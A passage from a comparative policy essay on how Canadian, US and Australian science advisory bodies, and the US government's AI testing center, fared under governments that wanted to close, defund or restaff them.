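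The Western Standard's *FREE PASS*, relaying documents obtained by Blacklock's Reporter, put Nemer's travel and hospitality expenses since 2017 at $415,835, an average of around $50,000 a year and about half of Carty's rate. In 2025, department officials questioned a separate claim that covered several days in Paris between meetings elsewhere, and she withdrew the disputed part, according to the Western Standard's *Trudeau-appointed science advisor tried to bill taxpayers for Paris holiday*. An adviser whose mandate includes international work will always have travel bills, and critics can understand these more easily than a report on research data.

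At her next appearance, on June 8, 2026, some Conservatives instead criticized the government for ignoring her. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026) records Tony Baldinelli asking about 665 proposed layoffs at the agriculture department, including 364 in its science branch. Nemer said the department had not consulted her about closing research centers. No one had consulted her about the cuts to science across the government since the last budget, either. She had not yet met with Carney, more than a year after the election.

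Unlike Carty, who had been shut out, Nemer met regularly with ministers and with Carney's staff. The minister responsible for artificial intelligence had consulted her on the national AI strategy, and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had just asked her how Canada could turn more of its research into products. Nemer said that not meeting the prime minister one-on-one hadn't stopped her from doing her job. This may be true for the requests that ministers choose to send her, but the decisions she was not consulted on were the ones where independent advice was most likely to be unwelcome.

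Nemer was still in office in September 2026, when the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *SMP 2026 Delegates Selected* (2026) named her as the Centre's partner in a program that brings scientists to Parliament. Her term runs until September 2027. Her post has already lasted more than twice as long as Carty's and has continued after the prime minister who created it left office. But the governing party has not yet changed since the post was created, as it did before Carty's office ended.

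### The Science Council and the Round Table

In 2022 the House of Commons science committee recommended establishing Nemer's post by an act of Parliament, and she reminded its members of this in June 2026. The history of the Science Council and the Round Table suggests that such a law would offer less protection in Canada than in the United States.

The Science Council of Canada dated from 1966, and Brian Mulroney's majority government eliminated it in 1992. The National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy advised on how to reconcile economic growth with environmental protection. Its closure is usually dated to 2013, two years after Stephen Harper won his first majority. Both bodies were closed even though they had founding laws.

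A bill to repeal an American body's founding law must pass the House and Senate, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Different parties often control the House, Senate and presidency, which is partly why opponents of these bodies so often settle for defunding them.

In Canada, a prime minister needs the support of the House of Commons to govern, and members of the governing party nearly always vote together. The Senate seldom defeats a government bill. So when one party has a majority in the Commons, ministers who want to close a body control the votes needed to repeal the law that established it. They still have to introduce a bill and defend it in debate, which takes time and causes them some embarrassment. They can shorten this process by putting the repeal in a budget bill with dozens of other measures.

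A founding law matters much more when no party has a majority. Carty's office had no such law, so Harper could close it in 2008 despite leading a minority government, and the opposition parties could only call a hearing. If the office had been created by statute, he would have needed another party's votes to repeal it. He could still have cut the office's budget, limited its mandate or left the post vacant, so a statute might have preserved little more than the office's name.

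The timing of Harper's two closures fits this explanation. He closed the adviser's office, which had no statute, while he led a minority government, and closed the Round Table only after he had a majority. Two closures are weak evidence, though, and he may have had different reasons for each. Studies that compare many agencies across parliamentary systems are a better test.

The Science Council lasted 26 years, far longer than Carty's office or the council that replaced that office. Its statute may have helped by making closure a little more trouble than it was worth to any one government. But the Science Council also existed while governments were building up their science policy institutions, so its long life is not good evidence for the value of a statute.

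Repealing a body's law also makes the body harder to bring back. ACUS could reopen under its old act, but supporters of a Canadian body whose law has been repealed have to persuade a government to pass a new one or accept something weaker, such as an order in council. Canada restored its science adviser by order in council in 2017. Trudeau could have done this as soon as he took office, because a cabinet can re-create such a post as easily as it can abolish it.

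Employees of the two statutory bodies are harder to trace than Carty's small group. Dufour's history mentions the Science Council's elimination only in passing and omits the Round Table, so it doesn't show where their staff went. Unlike Carty's seconded executives, staff hired directly by a council would not have had a home department to return to.

A statute would give Nemer's office some real protection under a minority government. Under a hostile majority, it would mainly delay the office's closure, perhaps by a few months while a bill went through Parliament and her two dozen staff could look for other work. The government would also have to explain the closure in public, which Harper's ministers did not have to do before closing Carty's office. Even if a statute required the prime minister to fill the post, he could probably still avoid asking for advice.

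## Mass dismissals from US federal advisory committees

Unlike a Canadian majority government, an American president seldom has the votes to repeal the law that founded an advisory body, but he has other ways to get rid of outside advisers. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the US government closed about 160 of its roughly 1,000 federal advisory committees, all but six of them after President Trump returned to office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The administration also dismissed all the members of some committees that it had no power to close.

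### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Federal advisory committees bring doctors, engineers, company managers and others from outside government to advise an agency, usually a few times a year. By 1970 there were so many that a House committee wanted general rules for them, which Congress set in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Under the Act, as described in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), an agency must file a charter stating a committee's mission and duties before the committee can meet, and must refile it every two years. Members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. Meetings are public unless the agency gives a legal reason for closing them, and the public can inspect the committee's records. Federal officials make the final decision on anything the committee recommends.

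A government employee, the designated federal officer, calls each meeting, approves the agenda and attends. The members can't meet without this officer, so an agency that no longer wants a committee can stop its work by never calling a meeting.

Agencies are free to drop some committees, called discretionary committees, but not others. An agency sets up a discretionary committee on its own authority or under a law that permits the committee but doesn't require it. To renew one, the agency has to explain to the General Services Administration (GSA), which keeps the government's database of committees, why it still needs the advice.

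When a statute requires a committee and sets no end date, only Congress can end it. Reuters' *Under Trump, expert advisory panels on the decline* reported that White House aides ordered the closure of a panel of historians at the State Department in 2017, but backed down when the department pointed out that a statute had created it. Even these committees need a current charter. GSA classes a committee without one as "administratively inactive", which means it still exists in law but cannot do business, much like OTA after 1995.

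### Two orders to cut a third

Presidents of both parties have tried to reduce the number of discretionary committees. President Clinton said in 1993 that advisory committees were growing "like kudzu", according to Government Executive's *Advisory committees dwindle, but costs don't* (1998). Three weeks after taking office, he ordered agencies to close at least a third of their discretionary committees by the end of that September.

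Stevens (1997), in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, testified to a House subcommittee for the General Accounting Office that only 28 of 64 agencies had made the required cut on time. By fiscal 1996, however, the number of discretionary committees had fallen from 833 to 530, or 36 percent. Clinton (1998), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, claimed a fall of 42 percent by fiscal 1997, from a lower starting count. Later Congressional Research Service reports apply the one-third figure to all committees, but by Stevens's numbers the total fell by only 23 percent.

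Clinton's order reduced the number of committees, but their total membership rose from 28,317 to 29,511 over the same period. The committees met 14 percent more often, and their total cost fell by just 4 percent after inflation. Stevens thought mergers might explain part of this, since agencies had proposed merging 196 committees.

Trump's order of June 14, 2019, also told agencies to cut one-third of their advisory committees, with a deadline of September 30. It exempted panels that review research grants or advise on consumer product safety, according to C&EN's *Trump orders US government agencies to cut advisory panels* (2019). At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 11 of 22 committees were eligible for closure.

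The number of closures required depends on how the target is read. The White House text applies it to committees that agencies had created on their own authority. There were 252 of these in fiscal 2017, so agencies would have had to close about 84. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order to Reduce the Number of Federal Advisory Committees* also counted committees that a law permits but does not require, and put the number at 144 or more.

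The order's effect seems to have been modest and short-lived. GAO counted nearly 960 committees in fiscal 2019, about 60 fewer than two years earlier, and some of that drop may have come before the order. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, and by fiscal 2023 the total was back above 1,000.

The counts below come from Stevens, the Congressional Research Service, and Stuessy and Marchsteiner. The breakdown for 2023 is approximate. The table leaves out the few dozen committees that presidents had created.

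| Fiscal year | All committees | Required by Congress | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,305 | 444 | 833 |
| 1996 | 1,000 | 438 | 530 |
| 2017 | 1,019 | 542 | 433 |
| 2023 | 1,021 | About 590 | About 400 |

Clinton's cut to the discretionary committees lasted for decades, but the total stayed near 1,000 because Congress kept requiring new ones. By 2023, more than half of all committees were required by law, up from a third in 1993, so an administration that wanted mass closures had fewer committees to choose from.

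### The closures of 2025

In his second-term order of February 2025, Trump named several committees for closure and told officials to find others that were "unnecessary". Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a reprint of an April 2026 analysis in *Nature*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) closed 77 committees in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, after closing two in fiscal 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) closed 14 of 52, and NASA 6 of 11. Early in 2025 a spokesperson for NIST, the home of the US AI testing center, told AIP that the order did not apply to NIST and that none of its committees had ended.

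Clinton's order removed more committees in total than Trump's did. Bloomberg Law calls Trump's cuts by far the biggest purge on record, but the GSA data it used go back only to 1997, after most of Clinton's cuts. If nearly all of the 160 committees closed under Trump were discretionary, his administration eliminated about 40 percent of discretionary committees in one year, while Clinton's took three years to remove 36 percent. The government created only six new committees in fiscal 2025, compared with a yearly average of 47 since 1997.

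The loss of advice is in one respect smaller than the number of closures suggests. More than two dozen of the closed HHS committees reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which moved much of their work to temporary panels. Scientists still review the applications, but the Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover those panels, so the public has lost the act's guarantees of balance and openness. Christoph Buettner, who chaired one of the old committees and leads one of the new panels, told Bloomberg Law that the quality of review had fallen.

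The count is too low in another respect, because many surviving committees hardly met. HHS held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an annual average of 255 over the previous ten years. Committees advising the Food and Drug Administration met on 15 days, down from 41 in 2024, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group.

The table shows the main closures and dismissals.

| Date | Committee | What happened | Legal basis | Replacements |
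|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Boards at the Department of Homeland Security | Department dismissed the members, later closed three boards and left about a dozen empty | Varies by board | New members for the Homeland Security Advisory Council |
| January 28, 2025 | EPA's Science Advisory Board and Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | EPA dismissed all members of both | Statutes | Clean air committee in March 2026; Science Advisory Board in April 2026, with 11 fewer members |
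| February 2025 | HHS committee on long COVID | Trump ordered it closed; it never met | Discretionary | None |
| June 2025 | Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices | Health secretary dismissed all 17 members | Created by the department | New members, whom a judge temporarily blocked in March 2026 |
| August 2025 | Six Energy Department science committees | Department closed them | Discretionary | One committee for all six fields, which first met in March 2026 |
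| August 2025 | Five NASA science committees | NASA closed them | Discretionary | NASA says it merged them into one |
| April 24, 2026 | National Science Board | White House dismissed all 22 members | 1950 statute | None by July 2026 |

News reports in January 2025 said that the Homeland Security dismissals included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was still investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. According to Bloomberg Law, Rudy Giuliani, the former New York mayor and Trump ally, later joined the Homeland Security Advisory Council. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lost his seat on the council in the January dismissals and then got it back.

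### The administration's reasons

The White House said the closed committees "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", according to WPSU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers. Then the Trump administration cut* (2026). White House spokesman Kush Desai told *Nature* that a glut of advisory committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Almost a third of the 160 closed committees had been recommended for keeping by the agencies they advised. The Transportation Department wanted to keep a board on the dangers of lithium batteries in aircraft, and the State Department wrote that it could not replace the insights of its council on overseas schools. It is difficult to call a committee redundant when its own agency disagrees, unless the White House knew something that the agency did not. The White House has not explained how it chose which committees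 to close. Some surely had outlived their purpose. Earlier administrations closed an average of 39 a year, and Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official who criticizes the 2025 closures, agrees that committees can become obsolete "vestiges".

Saving money is an even weaker reason. The Agriculture Department first told a member of its fruit and vegetable committee that it was closing every committee the law did not require, and later cited finances. The committee had spent $81,000 the year before, mostly on travel, and the member said the committee had been willing to meet by video.

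Brian Feinstein, who studies expert panels at the University of Pennsylvania, finds the closures puzzling even from the administration's point of view. Conservative presidents have often filled such committees with like-minded experts to counterbalance career civil servants, he told Bloomberg Law, and an administration that closes a committee gives up that option.

### Keeping the committee and replacing its members

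The act suggests that an administration will close the committees it is free to close and change the membership of those required by law.

EPA's two science boards are a good example. The agency needs its clean air committee in particular, because the Clean Air Act gives the committee a role in reviewing national limits on air pollution. Both parties have also made a habit of replacing EPA's advisers. In 2017 Trump's first EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, broke with custom by not reappointing members of another board, the Board of Scientific Counselors, when their terms ended. Within two months, 38 of the 49 members of its subcommittees had learned that they would not be reappointed either, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration really has very little use for scientists* (2018). The number of industry-affiliated members on the Science Advisory Board tripled between 2017 and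 2020, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), an advocacy group.

Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, then replaced the members of both science boards in 2021 to "reverse deficiencies" from Trump's first term. In 2025 EPA dismissed the members again. Its press office also blamed the previous administration, saying the aim was to reverse its "politicization" of the boards, according to NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let* (2025).

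The 2025 replacement was also slow, leaving the clean air committee without members for more than a year. The committee had been starting work on ozone limits when EPA dismissed it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the committee's new members include a steel industry official, and several members of the new Science Advisory Board come from the chemical industry. The Union is organizing a rival panel on air quality, so its description is not neutral, but the new members' employers are easy to check.

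The National Science Board fits the prediction less well, because by July 2026 there was no news of replacements. The White House cited the *Arthrex* ruling on Senate confirmation to justify the dismissals, and said it wanted to work with Congress to update the law. NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) reported that Duke law professor Jeff Powell saw "a puzzling disconnect" in this argument. He said that if *Arthrex* makes the board's powers unconstitutional, dismissing the members does nothing to fix the problem.

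The dispute over the National Science Board's independence began before the board existed. President Truman vetoed a bill to create NSF in 1947, partly because part-time scientists who did not answer to him would have chosen its director. In *How Much Should Politics Influence Science, and Vice Versa?*, Wagner and Olds trace the 2026 dismissals to that dispute. Wagner has worked with the board, and Olds is a former NSF official who had called for its reform. They also note that Trump had reappointed several of the dismissed members during his first term, which makes it harder to see the dismissals as a purge of Democratic appointees.

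The budget may have been another motive for the dismissals. The administration had tried to cut NSF's $9 billion budget by more than half, Congress had refused, and the White House was proposing a similar cut again. Keivan Stassun, one of the dismissed members, told the Associated Press that such cuts might be easier without a board in the way, in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026). The board was due to meet the week after the dismissals to finish a report on the state of American science. In mid-November the nominee for NSF director was about to get a vote, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 16, 2026* (2026), so the foundation may have a permanent director before it has a board.

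Leaving a required committee idle is even easier. Congress requires NIH to have a Scientific Management Review Board, which has traditionally advised on major reorganizations. NIH did not convene the board in 2025, while the agency was centralizing grant review and cutting thousands of projects. EPA's committee on children's health has been inactive since August 2025. Its members' terms expired in February 2026, and EPA had not filled the seats by July.

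By contrast, HHS had created the vaccine committee and could probably have closed it legally. Instead, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members, calling the committee a "rubber stamp" for drug companies, and appointed his own. Insurers and federal programs rely on the committee's recommendations when they decide which vaccines to cover, so controlling it was more useful to him than closing it. HHS had less need of its Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee, so it closed that committee and issued new dietary guidelines without it in January 2026.

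A statutory requirement therefore predicts fairly well whether a committee continues to exist, but poorly whether it has any members. That seems to depend more on whether the administration wants the committee's advice or endorsement. The president's control over a committee also matters. In September 2025, Trump renewed nearly two dozen committees created by presidential order, over which he has the most direct power. These are prominent cases, though, and a full list of committees required by statute might show that most continued with their existing members.

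### What the courts decided

Lawsuits have worked best when they challenged how an administration chose or used its advisers. During Trump's first term, the EPA barred scientists who held its grants from serving on its committees, and several courts ruled the policy illegal. Some of the policy's effects outlasted the rulings because the industry members who had joined while it was in force stayed on.

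In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers who disputed the consensus on climate change and had them review the science in private, without a charter or public meetings. Two advocacy groups sued, and a court ruled in their favor in January 2026, but the researchers had already published their report.

The American Academy of Pediatrics sued over the vaccine committee. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's appointments, finding that they probably violated the act's requirement of balance. That requirement puts some limit on replacing members, because an administration can't expect every court to accept a committee whose members all share one view. HHS responded to the ruling by rewriting the committee's charter to broaden its scope and focus on the risks of vaccines. The ruling concerned the new members, and *Nature* reported no order to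 reinstate the old ones.

In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the health secretary can remove members of the US Preventive Services Task Force and override its decisions. The task force is a volunteer panel that reviews evidence on screening tests. HHS has so far blocked it from meeting, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

None of these rulings reopened a closed committee. A future president who wanted to restore the discretionary committees would have to charter and justify each one again. Glen Staszewski, a professor of administrative law, told Bloomberg Law that this would take "lots of time and effort".

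### Members and the staff who served them

Most committee members are volunteers with other jobs. Agencies typically pay them $200 a day or cover only their travel. Alexandra Yonts, a pediatrician who sat on the HHS long-COVID committee, still has her clinic at a children's hospital in Washington. Former members say they miss having influence and a way to carry news between the agencies and other scientists. Netia McCray, a long-COVID patient who runs a nonprofit, had hoped to help others with the disease by serving on the HHS committee. She had been a member for a few months when she learned by email that the committee no longer existed.

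The career staff who serve a committee depend on the government for their living. They recruit the members, write the notices, arrange the meetings and keep the records. Stevens's figures suggest that their time accounted for about half of an average committee's cost in 1996, or about $75,000 out of $149,000. Few work only for a committee, because the agency supplies them from its ordinary workforce. When a committee closes, its designated federal officer normally still has a job.

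Their greater risk is that the agency cuts the whole office around them. HHS eliminated its Office of Long COVID Research and Practice in the same year it closed the long-COVID committee. McCray and her fellow members could go back to their clinics, laboratories and nonprofits, but the office's employees needed new posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that nearly 95,000 science employees left the government or lost their jobs between January 2025 and July 2026. Nobody appears to have counted how many of them had worked with an advisory committee.

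## Australia's climate advisers after the 2013 election

In September 2013 a new Australian government set out to close two climate advisory bodies, the Climate Commission and the Climate Change Authority. Greg Hunt, the environment minister, ended the Commission with a phone call. Only the Authority had a founding law, so Hunt could not abolish it without Parliament, and it still exists. The two cases are an unusually good test of how well a founding law protects an advisory body, because both bodies faced the same government and minister, although they did quite different jobs.

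### Two bodies from one government

Julia Gillard's Labor government set up the Climate Commission in February 2011 on its own authority. According to The Conversation's *Axing the Climate Commission splits Australians from science*, its job was to give the public reliable information about climate science, the economics of carbon pricing and what other countries were doing. The commissioners, led by the scientist Tim Flannery, wrote reports and held public events. Davis (2013) reported in *Climate Commission abolished by Abbott* that they had met more than 20,000 Australians by the time the Commission closed.

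The Authority had a much firmer legal basis. Parliament passed the Climate Change Authority Act in 2011, in a package of 18 bills that put a price on carbon emissions, and the Authority opened in July 2012. *Bills Digest no. 25 2013–14* (Talberg and Loynes 2013), a briefing for members of Parliament, names the United Kingdom's Committee on Climate Change as the Authority's model. The Authority had a chair, seven part-time members and the government's chief scientist, and a salaried secretariat did the analysis. The minister could give it general directions but could not interfere with the content of its reviews. Several laws required it to review climate programs on fixed dates, and required the minister to answer its recommendations in Parliament within six months.

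### A phone call and a public appeal

Tony Abbott's conservative Coalition had signaled before the election that it would close the Commission. Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission* reports that Hunt rang Flannery at 10 a.m. on Thursday, September 19. The new ministers had taken office the day before. Flannery told Wilkinson (2020), in *When the climate sceptics arrived*, that he was fairly sure the cabinet had not yet met, and he remembered the closure as the government's "very first act".

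Hunt said that the Environment Department would continue the Commission's "independent advice and analysis" and that the change would save A$1.6 million a year, according to *Australian PM abolishes climate watchdog* (2013). It is hard to see how a department that answers to a minister could be independent of him. The public might also have doubted its independence. In a 2012 survey that Talberg and Loynes cite, Australians trusted university scientists most for information on climate change. Government scientists ranked sixth and the government eleventh.

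The survey helps explain why the commissioners could carry on without the government. Several were professors, so they kept their jobs and their standing as scientists. They promised to continue as volunteers, and Hunt replied that it was a free country, according to SBS's *Flannery relaunches scrapped Climate Commission*. Within a week of the phone call, they relaunched as a nonprofit, the Climate Council, and asked the public to fund it.

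Global Voices' *Crowd Funding Revives Australian Climate Council After Government Axe* (2013) quoted the Climate Council's Facebook page, which reported 20,000 donors and more than A$800,000 in three days. The Council later reported more than 16,000 founding donors and A$1.1 million in just over a week. The figure of 20,000 may have counted donations instead of people. By either count, the average gift was well under A$100. The A$1.1 million would have covered about eight months of the running costs that Hunt expected to save.

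The Council kept the Commission's leadership. Flannery remained its public face, and another commissioner, Gerry Hueston, became chairman of its board. It is unclear how many of the Commission's paid staff moved with them. The Council is still operating and still depends on donations from the public.

Flannery said the Council would work in much the same way as the Commission, according to Yeo in *Australia Climate Commission starts fightback against Abbott cuts*. The Council sounded somewhat different, though. On the day of the closure, Flannery had told reporters that the Commission "stayed out of the politics and stuck to the facts". Five days later, at the relaunch, he said "we're in the middle of a Titanic struggle", as *Donors help reopen axed Australian climate watchdog* (2013) reported. The Council now openly advocates cutting emissions. Its members gained the freedom to do so, but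 a government looking for neutral advice has less reason to consult them.

### Two bills that never passed

The Coalition government could close the Authority only by repealing the act that created it, and it controlled the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Australia's elected senators are much more willing than Canada's appointed senators to defeat a government bill.

The bill to abolish the Authority reached the House in November 2013 as one of 11 bills to repeal the carbon price. The government argued that the Authority existed mainly to serve the carbon price and would have no purpose without it. It expected abolition to save A$22.2 million over four years. The bill would have made the minister responsible for the Authority's remaining reviews and removed the references to recommendations and the government's duty to respond to them.

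Talberg and Loynes found that most of the 37 submissions to a Senate inquiry did not comment on abolishing the Authority, though 11 opposed it. But Labor and the Greens opposed the whole package, and together they had enough votes to block it. They defeated the bill on March 3, 2014, according to The New Daily's *Abbott stifled as senate blocks bill to scrap climate authority* (2014). The vote was 38 to 32, according to Regfollower, a site that tracks regulation.

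The government tried again in June, and the House passed a second bill within three days. The Senate last debated it on July 10, 2014, according to Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* (2014). The bill lapsed in April 2016 without a final vote.

Parliament repealed the carbon price in 2014, so the Authority outlived the policy it supposedly existed to serve. Its founding act stayed in force, but it lost much of its work because many of its duties had come from other laws. In February 2014 it had recommended that Australia cut emissions by at least 15 percent by 2020, three times the government's minimum target. The repeal of the carbon price law ended both the government's duty to respond to that report and the Authority's role in advising on national targets. In 2015 Parliament also ended the Authority's regular reviews of the renewable energy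 target.

By the end of 2014 the government had agreed to keep the Authority for the rest of that parliament and to fund it until December 2016. Hunt also asked the Authority to study whether Australia should have an emissions trading scheme. The government had just abolished a carbon price, so the study was probably a concession to senators whose votes it needed.

### Inside the Authority

The table shows how far the Authority shrank while its act stayed in force. The figures come from the Authority's annual reports, except for the 2013 staff figure, which comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Review of departments and selected agencies*, and some of the vacancies, which follow from the members' dates of appointment and resignation.

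| Date | Staff | Vacant seats, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 32 | 0 |
| June 2014 | 20 | 3 |
| September 2014 | About 12 | 4 |
| June 2015 | 17 | 4 |
| June 2016 | 16 | 0 |
| June 2017 | 9 | 4 |

The staff peaked at 36 during 2013–14. Most stayed until they finished the report on emissions targets in February 2014, and numbers then fell quickly. The Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2013–14* (2014) attributes none of the departures to formal redundancies. Managers instead "encouraged and facilitated" transfers to other government jobs, which was possible because the staff were public servants. OTA's employees did not have that option. The chair, Bernie Fraser, a former governor of Australia's central bank, wrote that the organization had "already suffered serious damage".

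The members who resigned in 2014 were three company directors, Elana Rubin, John Marlay and Heather Ridout, and a former state treasury official, Lynne Williams. The remaining members were Fraser, the chief scientist and three professors. The Authority therefore lost most of its links to business, which might have given it some influence with a conservative government. Hunt left the four seats empty for more than a year.

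The Authority received no appropriation of its own for 2014–15 because the government had expected it to be gone by then. According to the Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2014–15* (2015), it ran partly on A$3.6 million from the Environment Department, whose minister was trying to abolish it. The chief executive and the chief financial officer both resigned in April 2015, and Fraser resigned in September. Shayleen Thompson then ran the Authority as acting chief executive on a series of short appointments that continued into 2018.

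The Authority still did what the law required. In December 2014 it delivered reviews of the renewable energy target and of a carbon credit scheme for farmers, both nine days early. Its staff did this by narrowing the questions and reusing consultations from earlier reviews, including one the government had commissioned from its own panel on the same subject. The government rejected one recommendation on the credit scheme and only "noted" the rest.

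Hunt appointed five new members in October 2015. The Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2015–16* (2016) lists Wendy Craik, a former head of the National Farmers' Federation who became chair in May 2016, and Kate Carnell, then head of the national chamber of commerce. The other three were John Sharp, a former Coalition minister who had been the National Party's federal treasurer until 2015; Stuart Allinson, an energy executive; and Danny Price, an energy economist. All five had relevant experience, but the balance of the membership had changed.

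The Authority's advice may have changed after new members were appointed. It finished its study of emissions policy in August 2016, and HotWhopper (2016), a climate blog, reproduced a dissent from the majority's report. According to the dissent, the majority had not related its recommendations to Australia's carbon budget, the total the country could emit by 2050 while doing its fair share. The terms of reference required it to do so, and the Authority had analyzed the question in 2015, before the new members arrived. Business and farming groups welcomed the majority report, while some environmental groups were disappointed. This looks like the effect of the new appointments, but members who wanted to give usable advice might have avoided another argument over targets anyway.

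The government then moved the Authority from Melbourne to Canberra in September 2016, saying that this would make it more efficient. The move did not need a Senate vote. Staff had spent months deciding whether to go, and within the year the secretariat fell from 16 people to nine, several of whom were new. The Authority lost a larger share of its staff to the move than to anything else since 2014.

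Two of the Climate Change Authority's remaining original members, Clive Hamilton and John Quiggin, resigned early in 2017, a few months before their terms were due to end. So did Price, after only 17 months. When David Karoly's term ended that June, none of the members appointed in 2012 was left. The Authority was still reporting that government policy was to wind it up. That year it spent about A$3.6 million, roughly half of what the government had expected to save by abolishing it.

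Labor returned to power in 2022. By 2024 the Authority had 65 employees and a budget of A$17.2 million, nearly twice its size at its earlier peak.

### What the founding law was worth

The act did little for the people who worked at the Authority between 2014 and 2017. It became useful later, when a friendly government could fund and staff a body that already had a legal mandate. Labor did not have to win a vote on whether Australia should have such an adviser, much as ACUS's supporters could rely on its old statute. The advantage was limited, because a government with enough Senate support could have passed a new act, as Gillard's did in 2011. The existing act probably saved a year or two of work and removed the risk of losing the vote.

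The act also protected the Authority only because of who sat in the Senate. If four senators had switched sides in March 2014, the bill to abolish it would have passed. Labor and the Greens voted against the bill mainly to defend the carbon price, so the Authority benefited from its connection to a larger cause. A less controversial adviser with a similar statute might have had nobody to defend it.

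The commissioners fared better than the Authority in the first few years. They lost their official standing within a day but kept their leadership, their audience and most of their purpose. A founding law would have protected the Commission's budget no better than the Authority's, and with one the commissioners might have stayed in a shrinking office instead of being forced out while the public was still angry.

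But the Authority could hardly have copied them. The Commission served the public, which could pay for the service directly, and Flannery had been Australian of the Year in 2007. The Authority wrote technical reviews for ministers and Parliament, and 16,000 people probably would not have donated to fund a review of carbon credit rules. A private version could have published the same analysis, but no law would have required a minister to reply. Plans to continue OTA's work privately faced the same difficulty.

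The commissioners' loss of official access probably mattered less than it sounds, because their main job had never been to advise ministers. The Authority's members kept their access throughout, but for several years they received little more than formal replies. Their access became more useful when ministers wanted something from the Authority. In 2017 the government that planned to abolish the Authority gave it seven weeks to help write a report on electricity prices and security, and its nine staff had to put aside their own research to finish on time.

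## The US government's AI testing center since 2023

The US government's AI testing center has had three names since 2023, and Congress has never passed a law establishing it. Congress gave the center $10 million a year for three years in a row, so its funding has been steadier than that of Australia's Climate Change Authority. Over the same period, the executive branch changed the center's name, mission and directors, which didn't require a vote in Congress.

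### From Biden's order to the layoffs of 2025

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order gave NIST much of the work the institute took on, such as guidance on testing advanced models, but the commerce secretary, not the order, established the institute. It dealt with risks to public safety and individual rights as well as to national security. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the government's guidelines for tests, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

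President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute lost its main assignments but stayed open because the order had not created it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month and later joined Anthropic, a developer whose models the institute had tested.

In February 2025, news reports said that NIST was about to dismiss some 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with few job protections. The institute looked especially exposed because it was little more than a year old. NIST dismissed far fewer, reportedly about 70 in early March. It is unclear how many of them worked at the institute, and there seems to be no public count of its staff before and after the dismissals. The threat of dismissal may still have led some staff to leave, because specialists in testing AI models can easily earn more at private companies.

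At least one well-known researcher, Paul Christiano, was still at the center in July 2026 as its head of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. He previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Departures of more junior staff are hard to trace, as they were at OTA.

### Two new names

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the institute poorly, because the institute could not regulate anyone. Lutnick was more persuasive in arguing that the center should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such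 as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign models as well as American ones.

The center's new duties included looking for backdoors in models from rival countries and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The center stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and testing. By May 2026 it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match its new instructions and had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests, some of which took place in classified settings.

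In February 2026, the center also started a program on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and asked the public for information on how to secure them (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In March, Edwards reported, it began working with a nonprofit, OpenMined, on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data. Unlike AHCPR, which dropped its guidelines, the center continued its technical work and expanded some of it, giving up little except the word "safety" and some of its broader concerns.

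The second renaming changed the center even less than the first. In late September 2026 Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. For now, the order defines SI as the technologies federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By September 30 NIST had retitled its main AI page, now *Super intelligence* (2017), and by early November the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's list of the center's duties that month matches Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new list also refers only to "NIST staff" where the old one named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which was supposed to help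 the center with standards.

### Directors who did not last

The center's leadership has been much less stable than its mission. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge in April 2026, and the White House made him resign four days later. According to a Washington Post account relayed in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, officials had realized that he used to work for Anthropic.

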